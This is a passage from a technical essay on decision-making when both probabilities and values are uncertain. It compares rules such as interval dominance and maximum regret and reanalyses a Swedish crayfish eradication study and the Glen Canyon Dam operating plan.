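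Troffaes proves that this order is general. An option that is best somewhere in the set always survives pairwise dominance, and an option that survives pairwise dominance always survives interval dominance. Interval dominance is still useful as a first filter because it needs far fewer calculations. For 100 options it needs 200, two for each option, whereas pairwise dominance needs 9,900. As the set narrows, each of these three rules rejects at least as many options as before. Choosing the option with the best worst case usually gives one answer even in complete ignorance, so a definite recommendation from that rule doesn't show that the analyst knows much.

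Whether to reject an option like number 5 is debatable. Troffaes points out that choosing option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 is worth 2.40 whatever the coin's bias, while option 5 is worth 2.35. This is a good reason to reject option 5 if the decision-maker is willing to let chance decide. But a divided town might reasonably prefer a compromise that everyone can tolerate to a lottery over its flood defences.

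The town's choice may also depend on whether one person is undecided or two people disagree. Suppose the council could spend £1 million on a barrier that would reduce the number of homes flooded from 40 to 16. With a 0.3 chance of a flood, the barrier is the best option for weights on homes between about 0.74 and 0.81. A leader open to every weight from 0.7 to 0.9 would keep it as possibly best. Two councillors, one certain of 0.7 and the other of 0.9, would both rank it second. The pairwise preferences they share are the same as the leader's, so comparing options two at a time could not reveal this difference. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane report a similar result for probabilities: choosing whatever is best under some member of the set can distinguish between any two probability sets.

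An option's regret depends on which other options are available, so adding an option can reverse the choice between two others even when the new option is not chosen. If the only options are worth x and 0.4, their maximum regrets are 0.4 and 0.6, so the rule chooses the first. Adding an option worth 1 − x raises the first option's maximum regret to 1, and the rule switches to the option worth 0.4.

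A more serious difficulty is that some rules depend on the scale. On the council's scale from 0 to 1, building is worth between 0.70 and 0.90 and doing nothing between 0.73 and 0.79, so doing nothing has the better worst case. In pounds, building costs £2 million and doing nothing has an expected cost between £1.4 million and £5.4 million, so building has the better worst case. Both scales represent the same preferences, since the analyst has only multiplied each utility function by a positive number and added a constant. Interval dominance also depends on the scale. If the utility functions are rescaled so that the certain prize is always worth 1, the gamble is always worth 0.9 and the intervals no longer overlap. Maximum regret favours building on both the council's scales, but could favour doing nothing on others. Checking for pairwise dominance, or whether an option is best under some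 member of the set, does not require a common scale.

### Which gap matters more

Suppose option A pays £50 for certain, and option B pays £100 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Let the utility of nothing be 0, the utility of £100 be 1 and the utility of £50 be x. Option A is then worth x and option B is worth p, so A is better if x is greater than p. The person choosing does not know exactly how much she dislikes risk, so x could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Based on the evidence, p is between 0.6 and 0.7.

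Learning p would never settle her choice, because x could still be higher or lower than p. Learning x would settle it unless x lay between 0.6 and 0.7, which is only a fifth of its range. Value ambiguity is therefore the larger problem here. But if the options stay the same while x lies between 0.6 and 0.7 and p between 0.5 and 1, learning x never settles the choice and learning p usually does.

"Usually" here refers to a share of the range, not a probability. The share can change with how the analyst expresses the range. With a flood probability of 0.3, building is better over 65% of the weight range from 0.7 to 0.9. If the analyst expresses the same range as a value for the 40 homes, from about £4.7 million to £18 million, building is better over 85% of it.

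One can also measure a gap by how wide it makes the interval of expected utility, as well as by whether closing it could change the choice and how much regret it can cause. With the original ranges, values matter more by all three measures. Uncertainty about x spreads A's utility over 0.5, while uncertainty about p spreads B's over only 0.1. Someone who knows p but not x can keep her maximum regret to 0.2 at worst, by choosing A, whereas someone who knows x but not p can always keep it to 0.05 or less.

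But the measures can disagree. Suppose two drugs treat the same disease, and a cure has a utility of x, between 0.5 and 1. The first drug cures 90% of patients, and the second cures somewhere between 85% and 95%. If the second drug's cure rate is 90%, its expected utility varies by 0.45 across the possible values of x. For any fixed x, it varies by at most 0.1 across the possible cure rates. Values therefore matter more when measured by width, but the choice between the drugs depends only on the cure rate, so not knowing x causes no regret.

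Whether values or facts matter more can also depend on whether we measure regret or changes in the choice. Suppose a road could take any of five routes over a hill or five routes around it. The routes over the hill are better by about 0.3 if the ground is stable and worse by about 0.3 if it is not. Within each group, the weights determine which route is best, but the routes never differ by more than 0.01. Five routes could still be best once the council knows whether the ground is stable, but only two once it knows the weights. Not knowing the weights therefore leaves more options open, but a mistake about the ground causes about thirty times as much regret.

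The result can also depend on what the analyst holds fixed. In the choice between £50 and the gamble, an analyst who set x at 0.75, the middle of its range, would conclude that p did not matter, but one who set x at 0.65 would conclude that it did. Varying each quantity at every value in the other's range avoids this problem, but it requires separate sets of probabilities and utilities.

Width and regret also depend on the scale. Setting the utility of a cure to 1 in every utility function removes the width due to x in the drug example without changing anyone's preferences. Asking whether the choice would change avoids this problem but treats trivial and disastrous mistakes alike. Regret is therefore the most informative of the three measures when the people involved accept a common unit, such as money. Otherwise, it is safer to report which options each gap leaves open.

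## Crayfish eradication in Sweden: bounding one expert's weights

In November 2012, someone in the aquarium trade reported marbled crayfish in the Märstaån, a small river near Stockholm. People caught 12 live animals there over the next month and later found a dead one. Every marbled crayfish is a female that clones itself, so a single animal can start a population. The species can also carry crayfish plague, which kills Sweden's native crayfish, and the river flows into Lake Mälaren, the country's third-largest lake. *Marmorkräftan i Märstaån* (Bohman and Edsman, 2013) describes this history and gives the first risk analysis.

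A few crayfish can grow into a very large population. A survey of a Warsaw park found seven marbled crayfish in 2019, and by 2025 the estimate for the park was 100,000, according to *Update on Marmorkrebs in Warsaw, Poland* (2025).

Nobody knew whether any marbled crayfish were left in the Märstaån. The winter had been very cold, and the main channel rarely gets above the 20°C they need to breed, though the shallow ponds along it heat up faster. Three rounds of test fishing, in May, June and September 2013, caught 38 signal crayfish, which are also invasive, but no marbled crayfish. This was weak evidence that they were gone, because traps in Germany catch few marbled crayfish even where they are plentiful.

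A panel from public authorities, universities, anglers and the aquarium trade narrowed 41 possible measures to six. The managers chose the mildest, informing the public and monitoring. Test fishing over two years produced no new finds, according to a fact sheet from the Swedish water agency, Havs- och vattenmyndigheten, titled *Marmorkräfta, Procambarus fallax forma virginalis*.

Sahlin and colleagues went back to this decision in 2021 and analysed it with a set of probabilities and a set of utility functions. In their discussion, they remark that value ambiguity "may be a larger concern than uncertainty". They don't test this, but they publish enough of their inputs for anyone to do so.

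### Six options and four attributes

The expert scored each option from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) on four attributes, assuming the option would eradicate the crayfish. Biotic impact is the harm to other species, and longevity is how long that harm lasts. Feasibility runs from "no obstacles" down to large controversy and a possible conflict with the law. Cost runs from under 50,000 kronor to over 500,000.

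| Option | Chance of success | Biotic impact | Longevity | Feasibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing except inform the public | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fishing: catch and remove crayfish | 0.05–0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Draining: drain the water, pick crayfish out by hand | 0.3–0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dredging: drain, dredge and sieve the mud | 0.4–0.7 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Biocide: drain and poison | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
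| Raising the pH: drain, make the water alkaline, pick by hand | 0.7–0.8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If crayfish remain after the treatment, the scores for biotic impact and longevity fall to 1 under every option, while those for feasibility and cost do not change. The utility of an outcome is the weighted sum of its four scores, so it also lies between 1 and 4.

The more drastic methods are more likely to work, but they do more damage and provoke more opposition. Which method is best depends on the weights given to success, damage and opposition.

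### From answers to weights

In ordinary swing weighting, people imagine outcomes in which every attribute but one is at its worst. For the river, one such outcome would be a treatment that is cheap but harms most species for more than a year and may be illegal. A crayfish expert has no experience of such a treatment and may not know how to feel about it. In Troffaes and Sahlin's version, the analyst can choose more realistic outcomes, and the expert can give a range instead of the single number required by the older method.

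The expert began by choosing two levels of each attribute that he felt comfortable comparing. The better levels together make up a reference outcome: a major impact on some species, lasting up to a month, from a method that meets minor obstacles and costs between 50,000 and 250,000 kronor. Four other outcomes differ from it in one respect each:

- the major impact extends to most species;
- the impact lasts up to a year;
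- the method causes large controversy and may conflict with the law;
- the cost exceeds 500,000 kronor.

He judged the controversial outcome to be the worst of the four. Each remaining question offers a choice between getting one of the other three outcomes for certain and a lottery that leads to either the controversial outcome or the reference outcome.

For example, the expert preferred to accept the impact on most species for certain when the lottery carried a 60% chance of controversy, but he preferred the lottery when that chance fell to 35%. He stated no preference between 35% and 60%, whereas a standard elicitation would have pressed him for the one probability at which he was indifferent.

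These answers set limits on the weights. Let k1 be the weight on biotic impact, k2 on longevity, k3 on feasibility and k4 on cost. Compared with the reference outcome, the wider impact is one level worse on biotic impact, so its utility is lower by k1. The controversial outcome is two levels worse on feasibility, so its utility is lower by 2 × k3. A lottery with a 60% chance of controversy therefore loses an average of 0.60 × 2 × k3 = 1.2 × k3. Since the expert preferred the certain impact to that lottery, k1 is at most 1.2 × k3. By the same reasoning, his answer at 35% means that k1 is at least 0.7 × k3.

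| Certain outcome | Prefers the lottery when the chance of controversy is | Prefers the certain outcome when it is | Limits on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact on most species | 35% | 60% | k1 between 0.70 and 1.20 times k3 |
| Impact lasting up to a year | 40% | 50% | k2 between 0.80 and 1.00 times k3 |
| Cost above 500,000 kronor | 4% | 10% | k4 between 0.04 and 0.10 times k3 |

The limits are linear, so the weights that satisfy them form a polytope. It has eight corners, one for each combination of the lower and upper ends of the three ranges. At one corner, k1 is 1.2 times k3, k2 equals k3, and k4 is 0.04 times k3. The four weights must sum to 1, so k3 is 1/3.24, or about 0.31, and the others are 0.37 for biotic impact (k1), 0.31 for longevity (k2) and 0.01 for cost (k4). At the opposite corner, k1 to k4 are 0.27, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.04. Only the corners need checking, so the analyst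 can find an option's highest and lowest expected utility with eight calculations for each set of probabilities.

Troffaes and Sahlin prove that an expert's honest answers always leave at least one possible set of weights if two conditions hold. First, the yardstick outcome must be no better than the reference outcome on any attribute. Second, when each range is narrowed to a single probability, the resulting equations must have exactly one solution, whatever the probabilities are. The crayfish questions meet both conditions because the controversial outcome matches the reference outcome except on feasibility, where it is worse, and each precise answer would fix the ratio of one weight to k3. Ordinary swing weighting is a special case in which the outcomes are extremes and the ranges are single numbers. A score of 40 out of 100 then means that a person is indifferent between an outcome and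 a lottery with a 40% chance of the best outcome.

Three questions are the fewest that can determine four weights summing to 1. Because every possible set of answers is guaranteed to be consistent, the expert's mistakes cannot show up as contradictions. Sahlin and colleagues suggest asking extra questions and taking any contradictions back to the expert. They ran the whole procedure twice with the same person, using slightly different levels the first time, and reached the same overall conclusions.

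### Probabilities, and the options that survive

Before the test fishing, the chance that crayfish were still in the river could have been anything from 0.1 to 0.9, according to the study. If they were there, the test fishing had a chance of between 0.1 and 0.5 of detecting them. Since it caught none, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of presence from t to

P = t(1 − a) / (1 − ta)

where a is the chance of detection. With t = 0.9 and a = 0.1, there was a probability of 0.81 that crayfish were present and escaped notice, and of 0.10 that there were none, so P is 0.81/0.91, or about 0.89. With t = 0.1 and a = 0.5, P is about 0.05. A summer without a catch therefore leaves almost the whole range open. The study describes t as the mean of a beta distribution, but with a single yes-or-no observation only the mean affects the result.

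Sahlin and colleagues show the resulting intervals of expected utility in a chart. Working them out again from the published inputs gives these figures:

| Option | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.19 | 3.91 |
| Fishing | 2.28 | 3.93 |
| Draining | 2.15 | 2.97 |
| Dredging | 1.92 | 2.65 |
| Biocide | 1.61 | 1.70 |
| Raising the pH | 1.58 | 1.77 |

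Interval dominance rules out the biocide and the higher pH, because their best results are below the worst result for fishing. The other four intervals overlap. The biocide is ruled out even though the study treats it as certain to work. That assumption was generous, because Bohman and Edsman warned that poison can miss crayfish buried in sediment, and the Märstaån has a lot of sediment.

Sahlin and colleagues then repeat the comparison at each combination of the extreme values for t and a. This is a fairer test because the crayfish are either in the river or not before anyone acts, so the same probability should apply to every option. They report that dredging is now ruled out as well, and that doing nothing, fishing and draining remain. They conclude that the analysis supports what the managers did, though fishing would have been better because it has the best worst case.

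With t = 0.9 and a = 0.1, the published inputs give dredging a best result of 2.30, just above fishing's worst result of 2.28, so strictly speaking, dredging is not ruled out. The study estimated its probabilities by random sampling, which may account for a difference this small. Draining depends even more on t. When t is 0.1, draining scores at most 2.97 and fishing at least 3.8, so draining is also ruled out.

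### Testing the remark on the study's own numbers

The calculations that follow are not in the study, but they use its scores, ranges and answers. Let K stand for k1 + k2, the combined weight on the two ecological attributes. The expert's answers put K between about 0.58 and 0.68. Doing nothing scores 4 on everything if the crayfish are gone. If they are present, it loses three levels on both ecological attributes, so its expected utility is

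4 − 3KP

With the weights fixed, raising P from 0.05 to 0.89 lowers the expected utility of doing nothing by between 1.45 and 1.71, depending on the weights. With P fixed, raising K from its lowest value to its highest lowers it by only 0.02 when P is 0.05, and by 0.27 when P is 0.89. By this measure, the uncertain fact matters at least five times as much as the uncertain weights.

Width can mislead, as it did with the two drugs that treat the same disease, so it is worth checking the choices too. Fishing succeeds with some probability f, and otherwise ends up where doing nothing does. Its expected utility is 4 − 3KP(1 − f), which exceeds that of doing nothing by

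3KPf

This is positive for every weight, every P and every success rate in the study, ranging from 0.005 to 0.45. Pairwise dominance therefore rejects doing nothing, the option the managers chose. Interval dominance does not reject doing nothing, because it compares the best case for doing nothing, in which the crayfish are almost certainly gone, with the worst case for fishing, in which they are almost certainly present.

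Sahlin and colleagues use interval dominance because the options affect whether any crayfish survive, which is a good reason to be careful with the success rates. But P, as defined here, refers to the river before anyone acts, and the expert's weights don't depend on which option is chosen, so an analyst can hold both fixed while comparing two options. Sahlin and colleagues do this for t and a but not for the weights, which they say cannot be refined in any straightforward way. Comparing the options at each of the eight corners would have been enough.

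The weights do matter in the choice between fishing and draining. If draining succeeds with probability g, its expected utility is 3 − 2KP(1 − g), and it beats fishing when

KP(1 − 3f + 2g) > 1

The success rates most favourable to draining are f = 0.05 and g = 0.5, which make the bracket 1.85. Even then, KP has to exceed 0.54 for draining to win. Since K is at most 0.68, P must be above about 0.80. If P is 0.89, the highest value the study allows, fishing beats draining by 2.54 to 2.49 at the lowest K, but draining beats fishing by 2.40 to 2.28 at the highest. The expert's hesitation about his weights therefore leaves this choice open.

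Draining can come out ahead only if the probability P that crayfish are present is very high and the success rates favor draining. If fishing has only a 5% chance of success, draining needs a better than 40% chance. If draining has a 50% chance, fishing must have less than about 12%. Dredging can come out ahead in even fewer cases, all with P above 0.87. When P is below 0.80, fishing is the best of the six options for every weight and success rate in the study.

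Better information about the weights could also settle which option is best. If K turned out to be below about 0.61, fishing would be best whatever the facts. Values of K below 0.61 cover a little under a third of its range, whereas values of P below 0.80 cover almost nine-tenths of P's range. These shares agree with the comparison of widths.

Comparing regret supports the same conclusion. Fishing can fall short of the best option by at most 0.12, and only when P is above 0.80, while doing nothing can fall short by up to 0.45. The loss from doing nothing depends mainly on whether there are crayfish to catch. If fishing has a 25% chance of success, that loss is less than 0.03 when P is 0.05, but between 0.39 and 0.45, depending on the weights, when P is 0.89.

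In the study that contains the remark, uncertainty about the facts is the larger concern by each of these measures. Sahlin and colleagues may have meant that values are harder to pin down than probabilities, since their next sentence is about the practical difficulty of eliciting both sets. Their remark is also about risk management in general, so the results for one crayfish river cannot refute it.

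### One expert and several interests

The weights came from one person, Lennart Edsman, who had worked with crayfish for more than 30 years and co-authored both the study and the 2013 risk analysis. The published list of contributions names him as the source of the expert judgement. His experience makes him well informed about the river, but his use of the method is hardly an independent test of whether it works for other people.

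The study names two sources of value ambiguity: unfamiliar outcomes, and interest groups with conflicting goals. Its bounds can capture only the first, because they show where one expert was unsure, and other people's firm convictions could easily lie outside them. He would rather see the cost exceed 500,000 kronor for certain than run a 10% risk of large controversy, but a municipal finance officer might disagree. The 2013 panel included representatives of the municipality, the county, the anglers and the aquarium trade, and the records show that some disagreement remained over how to balance cost, environmental impact and effectiveness. The 2021 study did not elicit their weights, though it notes that the method could use judgements from several experts.

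Letting K take any value from 0 to 1 gives a rough idea of how much their disagreement might have mattered. The weights could then change the expected utility of doing nothing by as much as 2.67, slightly more than the maximum change of 2.51 from P. Even the biocide could become the best option for someone who cared only about the ecological attributes, thought the crayfish were almost certainly there, and doubted that draining or dredging would work. The finding that facts matter more than weights in this case therefore depends on how narrow one expert's bounds were.

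But if P is below about 0.44, no set of weights puts any option ahead of fishing. Fishing has the top score on every attribute, so an alternative can win only by being much more likely to remove crayfish that are probably there. The 2013 panel put the chance that the species would survive and be able to reproduce in the river at 10–30%, and used that figure to set its starting probabilities. Taking 0.1 to 0.3 as the range for t gives a P of at most 0.28. People with those beliefs could have disagreed completely about the weights and still agreed on fishing. Someone who thought a few stray adults were likely to be alive, whether or not they could breed, would start from a higher probability and might reach a different answer.

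Conflict between groups enters the analysis through feasibility, because controversial methods score low on that attribute. A feasibility score is therefore partly a forecast of how strongly other people will object. The study gives feasibility between 0.30 and 0.39 of the total weight, so part of what looks like the expert's own values is a judgement about other people's values.

### Exact scores and uncertain success rates

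The study lets the weights vary but treats every score as exact. Sahlin and colleagues acknowledge they could have used ranges for the scores, and say the expert expressed no doubt about them. Small changes in the scores can still matter more than the whole range of the weights.

In 2013 the panel gave draining 2 for feasibility and dredging 3, but the 2021 study reverses these scores. If we restore the panel's two scores and change nothing else, draining can never beat fishing, while dredging can beat it by up to 0.34 when the crayfish are very likely to be present. Troffaes and Sahlin had used the panel's order in a simplified version of the problem in 2017. They also assumed that crayfish were certainly present and included experience with the method as a fifth attribute, on which dredging scored 4. Their analysis left two options, fishing and dredging.

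Fishing's dominance over doing nothing also depends on its cost score. Both options score 4 for cost, because that level covers everything from nothing to 50,000 kronor. If fishing cost enough to score 3, it would lose between 0.01 and 0.04 of utility. With P at 0.05, its advantage in removing crayfish is worth less than 0.03, so doing nothing could then be better, and in some cases the choice would depend on the weights. This makes the managers' decision look more reasonable than the dominance result alone suggests. They also did slightly more than nothing, since Bohman and Edsman's proposal included follow-up fishing at five sites in September 2014 to check whether any crayfish had survived.

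The 2021 study presents the success rates as experts' estimates of the probability of eradication, but the 2017 paper uses identical ranges and calls them hypothetical, chosen only to demonstrate the method. The upper ends of the ranges (0.25 for fishing, 0.5 for draining, 0.7 for dredging, 1 for the biocide and 0.8 for raising the pH) match the percentages Bohman and Edsman had reported of eight assessors who favoured each measure if crayfish were present. This may be a coincidence, or the experts may have used those percentages as a guide for their estimates. But the share of assessors who favour a method is not the probability that it works, since some crayfish may survive in the mud even if all eight support poisoning the river.

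Even if the success rates are wrong, fishing is better than doing nothing as long as it has any chance of success, if the two really do have equal scores. Wrong rates would matter for the choice between fishing and draining, which depends on the balance between f and g. The true range for the success rates may be wider than the published one, which is another reason to count the facts as the larger gap in this case.

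### Adding up harm and duration

The additive form is questionable for the two ecological attributes. It implies that prolonging the harm from a month to more than a year is equally bad whether the harm is slight or severe, but most people would probably mind a long disturbance more if it affected most of the river's species. If crayfish survive, the form also subtracts separate losses for severity and duration, which is why the sum of the two weights affects the results so much.

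If someone thinks of severity and duration as multiplying each other, no corner of the polytope can represent their preferences. Widening the bounds on the weights would not help, because the problem is the formula. A richer formula would need more questions. Sahlin and colleagues say the existing questions about hypothetical lotteries are already conceptually challenging for anyone new to utility elicitation, even with an introductory explanation in the software. They recommend a facilitator who knows the procedure well, and they say it is unclear whether the elicitation would work in a practical setting.

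## Glen Canyon Dam: fourteen agencies and sixteen hypotheses

Glen Canyon Dam stands on the Colorado River in Arizona, upstream of the Grand Canyon. Its turbines generate electricity, and the timing of its water releases affects fish, beaches, plants and archaeological sites for more than 200 miles downstream. In 2011 the US Department of the Interior began planning the dam's operation for the next 20 years. As part of that work, *Decision Analysis to Support Development of the Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental ...* (Runge, LaGory and colleagues, 2015) compared 19 strategies for running the dam.

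The weights in the crayfish study came from one expert, but Runge and colleagues obtained weights from 14 agencies, so their results can be used to compare the effects of disagreement about values and uncertainty about facts. They found that the best strategy depended on whose weights they used, but hardly at all on the disputed facts they tested.

### Beaches, fish and electricity

The dam's operators can release a short artificial flood, which carries sand up onto the banks and rebuilds beaches. Floods also help rainbow trout, a non-native fish that anglers prize. Some of the trout move downstream, where they eat young humpback chub, an endangered native fish. The floods cost money too, because they release water without generating power.

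Dam operators can control the trout by raising the river for a few days, so that young trout move into the shallows, and then lowering it quickly to strand them. Planners call these releases trout management flows. Crews can also stun trout with an electric current and remove them. Several tribes object to killing the trout because they regard life in the canyons as sacred.

The planners considered seven alternatives. Alternative A would change nothing. Alternative B, proposed by an association of organisations that buy the dam's power, would generate more valuable electricity. Alternative G would keep the river steady all year and use floods to build as many beaches as possible. Four alternatives came in several versions, such as B1 and B2, because the planners expected to choose between them as they learned more about the river. This made 19 strategies in all.

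Runge and colleagues judged the strategies on 18 measures. The table gives average results for four strategies on eight of them.

| | A: no change | B2: more power | D4: a hybrid | G: steady flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest number of adult chub in 20 years | 4,991 | 5,541 | 5,241 | 4,741 |
| Trout moving downstream each year | 36,699 | 24,172 | 40,936 | 58,533 |
| Electricity generated ($ million a year) | 148.5 | 150.4 | 146.7 | 142.9 |
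| Generating capacity ($ million a year) | 28.5 | 32.4 | 25.1 | 18.0 |
| Camping area (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Sand moved by high flows (share of total) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Riverside vegetation (4 means no change) | 3.66 | 3.12 | 3.95 | 3.40 |
| Years in 20 when crews remove trout | 0.07 | 0.30 | 1.69 | 3.05 |

Capacity is the power the dam can reliably supply in August, when demand is highest. Its value is the cost of replacing it with a gas plant. No strategy does best on every measure, so the choice depends on the weights.

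### Sixteen versions of the river's ecology

Ten modelling teams built a chain of simulations. A strategy's release rules determine the river's hourly flow, which affects power, sand, vegetation and water temperature, and these affect the fish. The teams ran each strategy through 21 sequences of river flow, drawn from records for 1906 to 2010, and three sequences of sediment.

They also varied their answers to three questions that people who manage the river had argued about for years:

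- Do autumn floods produce more young trout? Either they have no effect, or they have the same effect as spring floods but for one year instead of two.
- How well do trout management flows work? They reduce the number of young trout by either 10% or 50%.
- How much do water temperature and trout affect young chub? Each effect can be strong or weak, which gives four possibilities.

The first two questions have two possible answers each and the third has four, which makes 16 combinations. Four fish biologists estimated the probability that autumn floods help trout. The modellers treated the answers to each of the other questions as equally likely.

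### Thirteen sets of weights

The Department of the Interior invited 27 agencies, tribes and other organisations to take part in swing weighting, and 14 accepted. The form listed a range for each measure, such as 3,000 to 8,500 chub, or $120 million to $200 million of electricity a year. Participants scored the measures within eight groups, and then scored the groups against each other. The two agencies in charge of the plan, the Bureau of Reclamation and the National Park Service, averaged their weights, which left 13 sets of weights.

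The ranges on the form include the effects of wet and dry years as well as those of the strategies. The strategies' average values for electricity differ by only about $9 million a year, out of a range of $80 million, so even a heavy weight on electricity separates the strategies only slightly. Capacity varies more, by about $21 million out of a range of $40 million.

### The value of information for each agency

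To find out whether the disputed facts mattered, Runge and colleagues calculated the expected value of perfect information. For one set of weights, it is

(the sum, over all combinations h, of p(h) × the best score under h) − the best average score

The first part assumes that the agency learns which combination is true before choosing, and the second that it has to choose without knowing.

Suppose the managers care only about chub and have to choose among the four versions of Alternative C. Version C3 has no floods, while C1 has floods and trout management flows. C3 leaves more chub on average. But if autumn floods don't help trout, and trout management flows cut the number of young trout by half, C1 leaves an average of 36 more adult chub than C3. The published averages imply a probability of about 0.24 for that case. Learning the facts before choosing is therefore worth about 0.24 × 36,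 or between eight and nine fish, and Runge and colleagues report 8.5. If the managers can choose from all 19 strategies, learning the facts first is worth nothing, because a version of Alternative E without floods leaves the most chub under all 16 combinations.

Runge and colleagues then repeated the calculation using each agency's weighted score instead of the number of chub. For 11 of the 13 sets of weights, the value was zero. It was 0.07% of the score for the International Federation of Fly Fishers and 0.01% for the Grand Canyon River Guides.

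A value of zero here means that the same strategy was best under all 16 combinations. It would remain best whatever their probabilities, even if the biologists' estimates were badly wrong. The outcome for the fish still depends on which combination is true. Under strategy D4, the expected low point for adult chub ranges from 4,947 to 5,646. But the other strategies' results also vary, and not by enough to change which strategy is best.

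Uncertainty about future water and sediment mattered slightly more. Under the lead agencies' weights, knowing both in advance would raise the expected score by 1.5%, and knowing the river's flow alone would raise it by 1.1%. Under the other sets of weights, knowing both would raise it by between 0 and 2.5%. Nobody can forecast 20 years of rainfall, so the managers have to decide without this information.

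### What each agency would lose

The best strategy depended on the weights. D4 ranked first under ten of the 13 sets of weights. B2 ranked first for two power organizations, the Colorado River Energy Distributors Association (CREDA) and Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, and G ranked first for the river guides.

The published scores also show how much each agency would lose if the department chose a strategy other than that agency's favourite. The table compares these losses with the gain from knowing future water and sediment conditions.

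| Weights from | Best strategy and score | Gain from knowing water and sediment | Loss under D4 | Loss under B2 | Loss under G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agencies | D4, 0.628 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.174 | 0.023 |
| US Fish and Wildlife Service | D4, 0.590 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.156 | 0.031 |
| Arizona Department of Water Resources | D4, 0.560 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.113 | 0.082 |
| Arizona Game and Fish Department | D4, 0.553 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.151 | 0.021 |
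| Salt River Project (a power utility) | D4, 0.500 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.044 |
| Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems | B2, 0.495 | under 0.001 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.110 |
| CREDA | B2, 0.484 | 0 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.087 |
| Hopi Tribe | D4, 0.610 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.047 |
| Hualapai Tribe | D4, 0.646 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.169 | 0.058 |
| Navajo Nation | D4, 0.574 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.050 |
| International Federation of Fly Fishers | D4, 0.559 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
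| National Parks Conservation Association | D4, 0.647 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.231 | 0.013 |
| Grand Canyon River Guides | G, 0.669 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.285 | 0 |

D4 is an easy compromise for the river guides, who lose only 0.007. CREDA loses 0.039, and by its weights D4 is slightly worse than changing nothing. The others would lose much more under the power bodies' favourite, with the guides losing 0.285. D4 produces electricity and capacity worth about $11 million a year less than B2's.

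These losses have no common unit, since a hundredth of a point may not mean the same to CREDA as to the guides. Treating the scores as comparable anyway, and counting each set of weights equally, gives an average loss of 0.006 for D4 and 0.125 for B2.

Disagreement about values is therefore a larger problem than uncertainty about the 16 combinations, because it can change the choice of strategy and that uncertainty almost never does. The comparison with future water and sediment is closer. The average loss from not knowing them is about 0.0075, slightly more than the loss from settling on D4. The guides would gain more from a perfect forecast than from getting their favourite strategy. Values therefore strongly affect which strategy looks best, but have much less effect on how well people can do once a good compromise is available.

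### How a new option reduced the conflict

The agencies first saw results at a workshop in April 2014, before D4 existed. Alternatives C and E were then doing about equally well, although agencies ranked them differently. The lead agencies identified the features that made each successful and combined them into Alternative D. They took its monthly pattern of releases mainly from E and set its daily changes in flow about midway between the two.

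D4, a mixture of C and E, usually scores higher than either because it keeps most of what each does well. Version C1 moves a lot of sand onto the banks, but it scores poorly on vegetation (3.18) and shrinks the marshes to a quarter of their present area. Version E2 does well on vegetation (3.84) and loses little marsh, but it moves less sand. D4 moves nearly as much sand as C1, has the best vegetation score of any strategy and keeps about as much marsh as E2. It beats every version of C and E under 12 of the 13 sets of weights. The exception is the set from Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, which puts one version of E ahead by 0.002.

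Removing Alternative D from the published scores shows how much this helped. Six alternatives, instead of three, would then rank first under at least one of the 13 sets of weights. The fairest choice, meaning the one with the smallest maximum loss, would be E2, with a loss of 0.075 for the river guides. With D4 available, the largest loss is 0.039. The lowest average loss falls by a greater proportion, from 0.027 without Alternative D to 0.006 with it.

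This did not require any agency to change its values. The agencies also did not have to fill in the form again, because swing weights depend on the ranges of the measures, not on which options are available.

However, the designers knew which measures counted and had seen how the earlier options scored on them, so it's not surprising that their hybrid scored well too. Runge and colleagues also describe its gain over C and E as fairly small. A second hybrid based on Alternative B might also have reduced the power bodies' losses, but nobody designed one.

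### Why the disputed facts made so little difference

An advisory group of agencies, tribes and other interested parties had discussed the dam for many years. Its members often attributed their disagreements to different readings of the science, and they worried that uncertainty kept anyone from identifying the best strategy. If settling the science would not have changed most agencies' preferred strategies, some of the dispute about facts may really have been about values, as Sarewitz suspects of environmental disputes in general.

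Runge and colleagues offer three explanations for their result. The first is that people knew more than their arguments suggested. Decades of research have established that trout reduce chub survival, although the size of the effect is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

The second is that the value of information depends on the available options. The planners had expected low summer flows to be worthwhile if warm water helped chub grow, and not otherwise. But the strategies used these flows too rarely, and lowered the river too little, to warm it much. Whether warm water helped chub grow might have mattered if the options had included a device on the dam to control water temperature.

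The third is that the weights on other objectives can settle the choice even when a benefit is uncertain. Low summer flows may harm recreation and electricity generation so much that they would be a poor choice even if they do help chub.

The third explanation is about values, and it would not apply to someone who cared about a single measure. If the only goal were to keep trout from moving downstream, for example, learning whether autumn floods help trout would be worth 3.5%. That question matters much less when several agencies spread their weights over many measures.

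The result also raises doubts about the value of experiments. Alternative D included several, partly to learn whether to keep using measures such as trout management flows. Yet Runge and colleagues found little to gain from settling the questions they had listed. They still recommend monitoring the river and introducing new measures experimentally, because this might reveal problems nobody had thought of.

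### Facts outside the sixteen combinations

The 16 combinations also left out some known uncertainties, including the price of replacing the dam's generating capacity. At the 2014 workshop, the analysts used $65,000 a year per megawatt. CREDA objected that a realistic figure for the same type of gas plant was between $82,000 and $132,000. The final analysis assumed a different type of plant and used $50,100.

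That price could have changed the Salt River Project's best strategy. In a letter attached to its weights, the utility gave hydropower 100 of the 315 points it assigned across the eight groups and split them equally between electricity and capacity, so each has a weight of about 0.16. D4 beats B2 by only 0.009 under the utility's weights, but B2 provides about 146 megawatts more capacity. If the utility still valued each dollar the same, B2 would overtake D4 at a price of about $66,000 a megawatt. Learning the right price could then be useful to the utility, even though information about the fish had no value for it.

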